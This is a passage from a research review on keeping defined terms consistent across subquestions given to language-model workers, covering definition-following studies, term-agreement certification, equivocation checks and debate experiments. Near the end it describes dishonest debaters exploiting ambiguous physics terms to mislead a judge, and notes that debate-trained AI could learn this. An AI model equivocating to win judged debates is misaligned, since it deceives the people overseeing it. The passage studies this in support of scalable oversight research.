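In real contracts, definitions helped much less. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about how contracts use their defined terms, and its accuracy rose only from 78.7% without the definitions to 84.0% with them. With the definitions, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Those 83 were 7% of its previously correct answers, compared with 1% for DeepSeek in the invented vocabularies. Wu and Xiao had included extra hard questions, so these accuracy figures are not typical of the contracts as a whole.

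Some definitions depend on other parts of the contract. One question depended on a redacted exhibit, so no copy of the definition could have settled it. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by likely cause, attributing 53 to the reader using a term's usual meaning despite the definition, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links between terms and 15 to inadequate definitions. Wu and Xiao don't treat these labels as established causes. If the labels are roughly right, about a third of the remaining errors came from a reader that had the definition and didn't apply it.

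Another set of 671 contract questions gave a very different result. Accuracy was 77.2% without definitions, 90.3% with drafted explanations and 98.2% with the contracts' own wording. Wu and Xiao built these questions around the definitions, while the 1,500 questions started from clauses that use the terms. A definition may settle nearly every question about its own content but fewer questions about a clause that uses the term. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this may not be why the results differ. Workers in factored reasoning will usually face questions about text that uses a term, rather than about the definition itself.

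On some tasks, definitions made almost no difference. They changed the score for extracting clauses from contracts by at most 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Finding a clause about trademarks doesn't require knowing exactly which names the contract counts as "Trademarks", so sending definitions with such a subquestion uses tokens for little gain.

### Why voting and confidence missed the errors

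Wu and Xiao tested whether it is enough to ask each subquestion several times or to recheck only the uncertain answers, as it would be if missing definitions made a worker hesitate. DeepSeek V4 Flash first got 229 questions wrong, and the majority of its ten further answers was still wrong on 142 of them (62%). The share was 65% for familiar words with new meanings and 43% for words in their usual meaning.

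Voting fails here, as it does with workers who share a default, because every attempt lacks the definition and the attempts often end in the same wrong interpretation.

Wu and Xiao then measured how well two warning signs separated wrong answers from right ones. One was disagreement among the ten answers, and the other was low confidence as stated by DeepSeek. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

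| Type of word | Disagreement among answers | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Familiar word in its usual meaning | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The signs were weakest for the words that caused the most errors. Stated confidence was a much better sign for invented words, perhaps because a worker who sees an unknown word can tell that something is missing. This is another reason to use an invented label such as "J30", since a worker is more likely to show doubt about it if its definition gets lost.

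A worker's confidence becomes more useful once the worker has the definition. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, reports its confidence with each answer. On contract questions, the score for those confidence reports rose from 0.64 without a definition to 0.87 with a drafted explanation. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two scores come from different sets of errors. A sensible order is to supply the definition first, even if the worker is confident without it, and then send low-confidence answers to a person.

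Wu and Xiao found one good predictor of errors, but it requires knowing the correct answers. They gave each question and its correct answer to a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how little probability the model assigned to that answer before they supplied the definition. This measure predicted DeepSeek's errors with a score of 0.85. It also predicted errors when words had their usual meaning, so it identifies hard questions in general. Someone could use it to choose test questions for a new system, but not to find misread subquestions whose answers are unknown.

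### How far to trust the answer keys

Language models wrote the answer keys used for these results. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each collection against the source texts. Both models supported the key on 18 questions from the invented vocabularies and 13 from the contracts, but on only 3 from Reddit and 5 from the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. The Reddit and exchange sources often allowed more than one answer, and Wu and Xiao treat the results from those two collections as exploratory.

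One of the two authors then reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones where the checking models had disagreed. The source supported the answer key for 10 of them. Fourteen questions were invalid or lacked enough support, and three were borderline. One question offered only the letters A to D as its options, and another treated a removal as compulsory when the contract merely allowed it.

The sample was full of doubtful cases, so it doesn't show that half of all the keys are bad. Removing the 14 worst questions hardly changed how well the small model predicted errors, and the count of 93 repeated wrong answers stayed the same. But most of the keys haven't been reviewed. The large effects in the invented vocabularies would probably remain even if a fair number of keys were bad, while the smaller gain in contracts is less secure.

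### Following a definition in plain view

Models may have seen the definition and ignored it in the 53 contract errors where they seemed to use a term's usual meaning instead. Wu and Xiao tested whether models follow new definitions, using 1,244 human-written items that each give a word or symbol a new meaning and then ask a simple question about it. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of items, so the redefinition caused the change.

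DeepSeek's 63.0% is surprisingly low given that V4 Flash scored 96.6% with source definitions. The versions and tasks differ, and a short item that contradicts a well-known meaning may be harder to follow than a definition that fits the story around it. A high score on one kind of definition therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another. At their respective rates, GPT-6-astra would have a 96% chance of following every definition across 20 independent subquestions with redefined words, and GPT-5.6-terra would have only a 36% chance.

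Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, studied the same conflict in translation. They gave nine models new meanings for 150 common Mandarin nouns, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer", and asked for English translations of sentences that used them. Across all conditions, 75% of the translations used the supplied meaning. The rate was 86% when the rest of the sentence suited the new meaning, as in a sentence about ripeness, and 64% when it suited the old one. In a second experiment, where both meanings belonged to the same category and fitted the sentence, the rate was 80%.

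The rate at which models used the supplied meaning ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma-3-27B. Larger models used it more often than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was slightly lower for common words (71%) than for rare ones (79%). Most of these models are well behind current ones, so the averages matter less than the factors that raised or lowered the rates.

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's use of supplied meanings from 57% to 99%. When GPT-5.5 reasoned first, it used the supplied meaning in more than 99% of translations, except when the prompt told it to ignore new definitions. It then used none of them, compared with 29% without reasoning. Both Qwen models tested with reasoning used nearly all the definitions, including those the prompt told them to ignore.

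Even when told to ignore the new meaning, the nine models used it in 60% of translations in the first experiment, and seven of the nine used it more often than not. A glossary has the same problem when a word has its special meaning in one subquestion and its usual meaning in another. Adding "ignore this entry if it doesn't apply" may not be enough, and it is safer to leave the entry out where the word has its usual meaning. Wu and Xiao also saw models apply glossary entries to words used in their usual meaning, and found that stating where an entry applies reduced some of these mistakes.

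### Wording, position and later sentences

Whether a supplied definition is used also depends on how and where the prompt gives it. In the translation study, changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the use of supplied meanings from 75% to 57%. The drop was larger when the sentence suited the old meaning, so hedging gave the context more influence over which meaning was used. A plain dictionary entry worked better (82%) than the same definition presented as a rule in a language game (72%). If the parent question has fixed a meaning, the subquestion should state it without hedging.

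Repeating a definition in one place didn't help. With the definition between the instruction and the sentence to translate, one copy gave 75% and five copies in a row gave 72%. One copy before the instruction and one after the sentence gave 87%, and adding a third between them brought no gain. All nine models did better with two copies separated this way than with two side by side. For a subquestion that comes with a long document, this suggests putting the definition both before and after the document. Wu and colleagues used single sentences, though, so nobody has shown the same gain with long documents.

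A sentence after a definition can also undo it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. A prompt might tell the model to read "letter" as "mouse" and then give it the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average over such pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the swapped word ("letter") from about 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

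The researchers then put one more sentence between the redefinition and the unfinished sentence. After "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word as redefined, the model's preference for "letter" hardly changed. After "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse". That sentence had little effect when there was no redefinition to conflict with.

In the case most like a subquestion, the text after the definition uses the redefined word in its old sense. For example, a worker might be given a definition of an active user as someone who bought something, then read a report that uses "active user" for anyone who logged in. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, sentences that used the redefined word in its old sense weakened the effect of the redefinition but didn't reverse it.

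The test covered only one model, an old and fairly small one that answered without reasoning. It measured which word the model was likely to write next, which may differ from how the model understood the term. The result is a reason to be careful with documents that use a term in two senses, but it doesn't show how often current models change their reading. Repeating the definition after the document is an easy precaution, and so is adding a sentence saying that the report uses the term differently.

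### Restricting the words a tool accepts

A worker may fail to follow a definition in its prompt, but software can reject any term that is not on a list. *The Semantic Training Gap* reports a test of this in simulated factories, where Qwen3-32B answered questions by calling tools that search a database. To look up a station, the model had to give the tool the station's identifier.

During development, someone asked about failures at the bonding station, whose identifier was S4, and the model searched for "BOND-1". No such station existed, so the database returned nothing. The model treated the empty result as evidence that there had been no failures, although the bonding station had the worst record on the line that week.

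The experiment used 72 questions, 12 for each of six industries. When the tools accepted any text, the model invented an identifier in 31 cases (43%), and only 14 questions gave correct results. When the tools accepted only identifiers from the factory's own list, the model invented none and all 72 results were correct. The paper is inconsistent about the other failures. In one place it counts 27 empty results among the invented identifiers, and in another it counts them separately.

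The zero follows from the design, because the software blocks invented identifiers. Without the restriction, other models would probably invent identifiers at a different rate, and the lists were short, with 6 or 14 stations. The restricted tools also received information about each station, such as its possible faults and applicable regulations. The author expects that the list alone would have removed most of the errors, but didn't test it separately from the extra information.

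Invented names are also a different problem from changed meanings. A list ensures that an identifier exists, but not that it is the right one. S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace factory and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical one, so a worker with the wrong factory in mind could send a valid request. Similarly, a field called "active_users" keeps a worker from making up a field name, but not from filling the field with a count of logins.

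Enforcing the meaning as well requires building the rule into the tool. A function that counts the people who bought something in the 30 days before a given date returns the same number to every worker who calls it with that date, whatever they think "active user" means. A worker can still call the wrong function or give the wrong date. And if the rule is wrong, every worker gets the same wrong number, as with an error in a glossary. This approach works for terms that a program can compute, but not for one like "serious complaint", which needs judgement.

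### Glossaries compared with restated definitions

None of these studies compares a glossary with restated definitions in a tree of subquestions. The nearest comparison is a side experiment by Wu and Xiao, in which a search system found passages for each question and the researchers added definitions in different ways. Without the additions, the right definition appeared in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages retrieved from contracts, depending on the search method. With their best search method, accuracy was as follows:

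| What the model received | Contracts (1,200 questions) | Reddit glossary terms (851) | Other words from Reddit (540) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 82.1% | 83.9% | 90.7% |
| Passages and selected definitions | 87.1% | 94.1% | 89.8% |
| Passages and definitions of all terms detected | 88.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Passages and the full glossary | 87.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |

For contracts, adding the definition of every detected term is similar to restating definitions in each subquestion. Adding these definitions scored 0.6 points higher than using the full glossary, a difference of about seven questions in 1,200, which is too small to favor either method. Both were clearly better than leaving the definitions to the search system. The glossary had at most 30 entries, so a much longer one might have done worse.

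Selected definitions looked better than the glossary for Reddit terms, and they added an average of about 39 words or symbols per Reddit question, compared with 2,766 for the glossary. But Wu and Xiao had chosen the definitions using a score that relied on the answer keys, and for some questions the score included the question being tested. When they removed that overlap, some of the new selections had never been tested, so accuracy on the glossary terms could be anywhere from 85.9% to 93.3%, a range that includes the glossary's 90.7%.

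Each question in this experiment stood alone, so the results don't test the main advantage of a glossary, which is that all workers get the same wording. If a model writes each restated definition afresh, the wording could differ slightly between subquestions. A program could instead copy the definitions from one master list, which would give every worker identical wording and still put the definition beside the question. A fair trial would run the same tree of subquestions with a glossary, with copied definitions and with neither, and count changed meanings as well as wrong final answers.

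## Testing whether two workers use a term alike

Two workers who have read the same definition may still apply it differently, and neither is likely to notice. A direct check is to give both workers the same cases, ask whether the term applies to each, and count how often their answers contradict each other. Schoenegger and colleagues turned this check into a procedure with a statistical limit on disagreement. They gave the example of two agents with different ideas of "high-risk".

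### How far ordinary meanings differ

People interpret even everyday words differently. One US government survey asks whether the respondent has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. When Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked people in 2000 what they had counted, about half had counted only puffs they inhaled, while the rest had counted every puff. 23% counted only cigarettes they finished, and 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) reports that across the 37 concepts in that study, only 51% of respondents accepted the most common interpretation.

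People also overestimate how many others agree with them. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions comparing animals or politicians, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. They tended to guess about two-thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. When asked a question again, they gave the same answer 88% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the differences between people.

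Marti and colleagues estimate from the pattern of answers that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. People with different variants can still apply a noun to the same things. For example, two people can disagree about whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale and still pick out the same animals as seals. The paper also reports that two random people agreed only 50% of the time, with averages for single words as low as 33%. Simple agreement on questions with two options can't fall much below half in a large group, so it's unclear what the reported agreement rate measures. The cigarette survey is closer to drift because it concerns what people include in a count.

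Someone writing subquestions for a language model may also overestimate shared understanding. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students conversations with a chatbot. In one, the chatbot says that the cafeteria is open, the user finds it closed, and the user then thanks the chatbot for sending her there. The chatbot has no information about the closure, but in 35.8% of answers about such conversations, students said it would take the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1.4% when nothing suggested sarcasm. A writer who has just read a definition can just as easily forget that the worker hasn't read it, though the study tested sarcasm rather than defined terms.

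### Why matching definitions are not enough

Asking each worker to define a term is quicker than testing it on cases, and it catches some differences in interpretation. But people can give similar definitions and still have different things in mind. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) had 125 people define nine everyday concepts and choose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of each one. The definitions of "jacket" were the most alike, yet people split 58 to 60 on one pair of jackets and 53 to 65 on another. All the descriptions were of jackets, so people disagreed about what is typical of a jacket, not about what counts as one. Still, when a program used definitions to predict these choices for all nine concepts, it was right 63.0% of the time with a person's own definition and 60.6% with someone else's.

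Language models can also state a definition correctly but fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to classify, write or edit examples of them. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

Asking workers to pick a dictionary sense doesn't solve the problem, because dictionaries draw finer distinctions than readers can apply consistently. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), expert reviewers chose from an average of 7.7 senses per word, and no two of them agreed exactly more than 59% of the time.

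### From a rabbit to a list of cases

The idea of testing meaning by behaviour comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A speaker says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't ask for a definition, but can say "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees. Quine defined the sentence's *stimulus meaning* for that speaker as the situations that prompt a yes and those that prompt a no.

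Schoenegger and colleagues apply this to AI agents, using recorded cases such as images, transactions or posts that need moderating. For each term, the tester does the following:

1. Give both workers the same cases and record a verdict of yes, no or neutral from each.
2. Count the cases where at least one worker answered yes or no. Call this number *n*.
3. Count the cases where both did. These are the eligible comparisons, *k*.
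4. Count the contradictions, *c*, where one worker said yes and the other said no.
5. Calculate an upper bound, *u*, on the true rate of contradiction, and the coverage, *k*/*n*.
6. Certify the term if *u* is no higher than a chosen limit and coverage is no lower than a chosen floor.

The workers then use only certified terms for decisions they must agree on. All the verdicts go into a public record, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

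The floor on coverage matters because neutral verdicts don't count as contradictions. Schoenegger and colleagues set it at 10% in their simulations. Suppose two workers agree on 52 of 520 cases, and on the other 468 one worker decides while the other stays neutral. Coverage is then 10%, so the term can pass even though the workers treated nine-tenths of the cases differently. A much higher floor would suit factored reasoning, where a worker counting active users has to include or exclude every person.

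Each case should also state all the relevant facts. Quine's speaker might say yes to a mere movement in the grass because he saw rabbits there earlier. Similarly, two workers may disagree about whether a customer is active because one knows about a purchase that the other doesn't, even though they understand the term alike.

### How many cases a term needs

A small sample can look clean by luck, which is why the procedure uses an upper bound and not the observed rate. If *p* = *c*/*k* is the share of comparisons that were contradictions, the Wilson upper bound is

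*u* = [*p* + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*),

where *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for a one-sided bound at 95%. With no contradictions, *p* is zero and the formula shrinks to *u* = *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), or about 2.706/(*k* + 2.706). For a limit of 5%, 51 comparisons give 5.04%, which fails, and 52 give 4.95%, which passes. One contradiction raises the requirement to 87 comparisons.

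Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is within the limit with at least the chosen confidence. But the Wilson bound is an approximation. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the chance of 52 comparisons without a contradiction is 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, more than the 5% the theorem allows. An exact calculation requires 59 comparisons with no contradictions, or 93 with one.

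The confidence level also applies to the test, not to the list of terms that pass it. If 100 terms all had true rates slightly above 5%, about seven would pass a test of 52 comparisons, all of them wrongly.

Good terms often fail the test too. If two workers contradict each other on a term 2% of the time, the term has only a 35% chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction. A test that allows some contradictions can give it a 90% chance of passing, but needs about 300 comparisons. These take a language model little compute, but a person who spends 20 seconds on each case needs about 17 minutes for 52 cases and 100 minutes for 300. With human workers, it makes sense to start with a short test for large differences. If two workers contradict each other on 30% of cases, ten cases have a 97% chance of revealing at least one contradiction.

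### The price in vocabulary

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated pairs of agents that shared six colour words. They set the limit at 5% and added some random errors to every agent's verdicts.

| How the two agents differed | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
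| Moderately, on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Randomly, on everything | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

In the moderate case, disagreement fell by 72%, but more than half of the words became unavailable. In the last row, 95 of the 100 runs certified no terms, so the 1.8% comes from only five runs. The test also rejects words when nothing is wrong. In the top row, the agents had identical rules for using the words, yet on average more than two of the six words failed.

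The procedure had similar results with real language models. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on different examples so that they would apply six content-moderation terms differently. They raised the limit to 6%. "Benign" and "sensitive" passed, and "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. On 50 new cases, disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with the two that passed. Two terms and 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on language models but gives little evidence of how much it would help larger ones.

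Two moderators who can use only the words "benign" and "sensitive" can't tell each other that a post is misleading. Factored reasoning also can't drop a term that fails the test, because the parent question still depends on it. If "active user" fails, someone has to rewrite the subquestion in words that pass, such as "people who bought something from 1 to 30 June", or improve the definition and test the term again.

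A certificate can also go out of date when a model, its instructions or its subject matter changes. When the researchers changed one agent's use of a term partway through another simulation, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting on fresh cases removed the affected term, which brought disagreement back to about 2% but cut the average number of certified terms from 4.4 to 3.5. In factored reasoning, a new model version or a reworded definition is a good reason to retest.

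### Agreement on the wrong meaning

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest recovering a lost term by having the agent with fewer yes-or-no verdicts adopt the other's usage. This makes the agents agree, but the agent with more yes-or-no verdicts may be the one that misread the term. Reid and colleagues warn that agents adapting to one another can both move away from what the person who set the task meant.

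A shared misreading can pass the test without any such adaptation. Take the shop's question again, in which an active user is someone who bought something from 1 to 30 June. Two workers both count people who logged in that month:

| Case | Author's answer | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in and bought a lamp on 10 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logged in every day in June but bought nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
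| Bought a chair by phone on 12 June and never logged in | Yes | No | No |
| Last bought something and last logged in on 31 May | No | No | No |

The workers never contradict each other, but both are wrong about half the cases. Testing more cases of the same kind would only make their agreement look more certain. Related models are especially prone to sharing errors like this. Kim and colleagues found two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, though that figure covers wrong answers of every kind.

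The remedy is for whoever wrote the parent question to answer all the cases before the workers see them. The tester then uses the same formula to compare each worker's answers with the author's. If the author hesitates over a case, the definition has a gap, which is better to find before the work starts.

Comparing workers with the author also limits how much they can contradict each other. Whenever one worker says yes and another says no, one of them must contradict the author. So if each worker contradicts the author on at most 5% of cases, two workers contradict each other on at most 10%. To keep that figure to 5%, each worker must contradict the author on at most 2.5% of cases. Under the Wilson rule, showing this takes 106 comparisons per worker without a contradiction.

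Testing each worker against the author is also easier when there are many workers. Schoenegger and colleagues designed their procedure for two agents, so using it on every pair of 20 workers would take 190 comparisons per term. Testing each worker against the author takes only 20.

### Phrases, counts and the choice of cases

Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two workers may agree on what "high" and "risk" mean but differ on "high-risk", and that a word such as "sensitive" can mean different things in medicine and politics. It is therefore safest to test the whole phrase, in the kind of text where the subquestion uses it. When an answer depends on several phrases, the small remaining risk that workers understand each one differently adds up, as does the risk of misreading subquestions.

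Two workers can agree on whether a term applies and still disagree on how many things it applies to. Quine observed that a speaker who says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears might be referring to rabbits, parts of rabbits or brief stages in a rabbit's life. The speaker would give the same yes and no verdicts in all three cases. Similarly, if a shop sends an order in three parcels, two workers can agree that the record contains an order, but one may count it once and the other three times. If answering the subquestion requires a count, some test cases should require one too.

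The cases should come from the records that the workers will use, because the bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If every test case is a customer who both logged in and bought something, both readings of "active user" will give the same answer every time. Extra borderline cases help expose differences between readings, but the tester should report them separately because including them would distort the estimated rate.

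The test should include clear cases as well as borderline ones. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), some people adjusted cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and others rated the emotions. The raters disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or a negative emotion, but their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. This suggests that a tester who checks only borderline cases could miss some differences between workers, although ratings of degree don't show that people would disagree over a plain yes or no.

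## Checking for a changed meaning when the answers are combined

Even when someone writes the subquestions carefully, a few terms may still change meaning, and recomposition is the last chance to notice. In the shop example, an answer of "120,000" doesn't show that the worker counted logins. Workers should therefore return, along with the answer, the meaning they gave each marked term and, if it is short enough to read, a list of what they counted.

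### Putting the worker's reading into the argument

Suppose the worker reports having counted "people who logged in from 1 to 30 June". The argument for the parent answer runs as follows:

- the shop took $1.2 million in June;
- it had 120,000 active users;
- so revenue per active user was $10, down from last year's $20.

Whoever combines the answers should replace "active users" in the premise with what the worker took it to mean, and "active user" in the conclusion with the parent question's definition. The argument then becomes that the shop took in $1.2 million and 120,000 people logged in, so revenue per person who bought something was $10. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

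Using the worker's reading throughout would hide the problem, because the result is a valid argument about revenue per login. Comparing the workers' readings only with one another would also hide it if the workers all misread the term in the same way.

The list of counted items, if there is one, shows whether the worker actually applied the reading it reported.

A language model that compares the two definitions can miss a difference between them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot altered definitions. All the models missed 69 of them. One was a definition of "conversational" that had lost the words "between the user and the system", and the models supplied the missing meaning from prior knowledge. It is safer to have a program mark every word that differs, and then decide whether each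 difference matters.

### Asking about a boundary case

Even if the worker reports the right definition, "people who bought something in June" doesn't specify whether to count someone who bought a lamp on 29 June and returned it the next day. Whoever combines the answers can check by asking the worker whether the count included a case that two plausible readings would treat differently. In the primes example, that case is the number 5.

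The boundary question should not reveal which answer would make the argument hold. If the worker is a language model, one can restore its context as it stood just after its answer and add only this question. A new worker is a poor substitute because it may read the term differently from the worker that did the counting.

### Restating the argument without the word

Philosophers have a test for disagreements that are only about words. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People can agree about every movement and still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

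Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination:

1. Ban the suspect word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not only about the word. If there is none, it probably was.

Suppose two workers disagree about whether the shop had more than 100,000 active users. If they stop using the word "active", both accept that 40,000 people bought something and 120,000 logged in, so no disagreement remains. Chalmers notes that the choice of meaning can still matter, for example when a contract or a law uses the word. It also matters in factored reasoning, because the word already has a fixed meaning in the parent question.

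Chalmers also mentions merely verbal *agreement*, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. An equivocation can go unnoticed during recomposition in the same way. The remedy is to write out the whole argument without the ambiguous word. Someone who has to write "120,000 people logged in" and "last year's revenue was $20 per buyer" is unlikely to compare the two figures by accident.

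If the full wording is clumsy, numbered labels can mark the different meanings instead. Chalmers calls this the subscript gambit. For example, active₁ could mean "bought something in June" and active₂ could mean "logged in during June". The mismatch is then easy to see, because the argument uses revenue per active₂ user to support a conclusion about active₁ users.

The method doesn't require an exact definition, because the new sentence only has to capture part of what the two sides disagree about. For example, workers who disagree about whether a complaint was serious may be able to say that they disagree about whether the customer lost money, without first defining "serious".

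The method fails when no suitable words are left. Two people may agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether it was right. They can't state their disagreement without "right", "ought" and similar words, but Chalmers doesn't conclude that it was only verbal. He calls the concepts behind such words *bedrock*, and his other candidates are consciousness and existence. He thinks bedrock concepts are rare. A dispute about whether something is a car, in his view, is always about other facts or about the word. If a parent question is about what someone ought to do, the workers may disagree on the substance even if they can't restate their disagreement in other words.

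A more common difficulty is that the replacement words are ambiguous too. Chalmers proposes repeating the test on those words. Someone also has to suspect a word before they can test it.

### Asking a model to find the word

A language model could check the complete argument for a word that changes meaning, but there seem to be no current figures for how well models do this. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) includes equivocation as a category in a collection of faulty arguments from Reddit. *ArgBench* (2026) reports scores from 0.21 to 0.51 for detecting fallacies in one test set, but these scores combine many kinds of fallacy.

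High scores on such tests can also be misleading. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, trained a classifier that wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid arguments in a standard test set as fallacies. They also wrote valid arguments with the same pattern as common fallacies, such as one that appeals to a climate scientist where the fallacy would appeal to a talk-show host. The classifier flagged 58.9% of these. Three language models that had not been trained on the test sets also tended to react to the pattern of an argument rather than to any fault in it.

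Their experiment covered eight kinds of fallacy, such as false authority and slippery slopes. For equivocation, the matching valid argument would contain an ambiguous word but use it in one sense throughout. A model that flags every argument containing the word "active" would catch all the equivocations on it, but it would be useless as a checker because it would also flag the valid arguments. A test of a model for this job should therefore use pairs of arguments that differ only in whether the word keeps its meaning.

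The closest figures for equivocation alone measure whether a model gets fooled. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, asked models factual questions and kept the cases where the model answered correctly and didn't accept a bare false claim. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the false claim. These are the percentages of cases in which the model still hadn't switched to the wrong answer:

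| Model | Equivocation | Average of ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 89% |

Equivocation was unusually effective against the Llama models. All four models are old, and newer ones may resist it better. The arguments also combined equivocation with invented facts, which may have caused some of the failures. And a model can keep its answer because it knows that oxygen is the most common element in the Earth's crust, without noticing the equivocation. A model that combines subanswers often can't rely on such knowledge, because it doesn't know the right answer beforehand.

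### Debates about physics

So far the workers have had no reason to hide what they meant, but rewarding them for having their answers accepted would give them one. In AI safety research, *debate* is a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker system judges them. A system trained to win debates may learn that ambiguous words help it win.

A team at OpenAI studied this in the second half of 2019, using people in place of the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between two experts in front of a non-expert judge. One expert argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water and melts, does the water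 level rise, fall or stay the same? The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

The early debates were free exchanges of messages of up to 350 characters. They didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or answer with another question.

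The team then gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim it supported, could have at most 250 characters. Each debater then had another 250 characters for objections to the other's argument. The recipient of an objection could accept or challenge it. The team let the dishonest debater choose one challenged objection as the subject of the next round, to make the test harder for the honest side. The judge decided only the last round, and its winner won the debate.

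This forced the debaters to argue about one narrow claim, but it also removed much of the text that had made the claim's meaning clear. Barnes and colleagues write that seemingly simple phrases "frequently" had several reasonable readings, and that the choice between them could decide the debate. They don't say how many debates they ran or how many were decided by such a phrase. Their experience shows that a skilled opponent can find ambiguity in ordinary physics terms, but not how often such ambiguity would affect cooperative workers.

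### The iceberg and its air

In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Some invented numbers help to show what is wrong. Suppose the iceberg has 100 litres of ice, which weighs as much as 92 litres of water, and a 10-litre bubble below the waterline. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. When the air escapes, water fills the hole:

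| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 82 litres | 92 litres |
| Air | 10 litres | 0 litres |
| Ice and air together | 92 litres | 92 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases from 82 to 92 litres, but this doesn't make the water spill over, because water has replaced the air. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, an increase in its displacement would raise the water level, but there is no increase. As is usual in an equivocation, the debater can claim to have meant only the ice when the opponent challenges the increase, and the ice and the air when the opponent challenges the spill.

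"Displacement due to the iceberg" has even more possible meanings. It might mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the displacement caused by the weight of the ice, and it might include the air the iceberg displaces above the water.

An honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues give a sample explanation that takes more than 220 of the 250 characters, which leaves almost no room for any other argument. In their experience, such explanations didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas.

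### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which means asking an earlier copy of the other debater what it meant. It works like this:

1. A debater chooses something that the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after writing that text, answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that came later.
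3. The debater can put the same question to several such copies, perhaps ten.
4. The debater can show the judge one of the answers in place of an argument.

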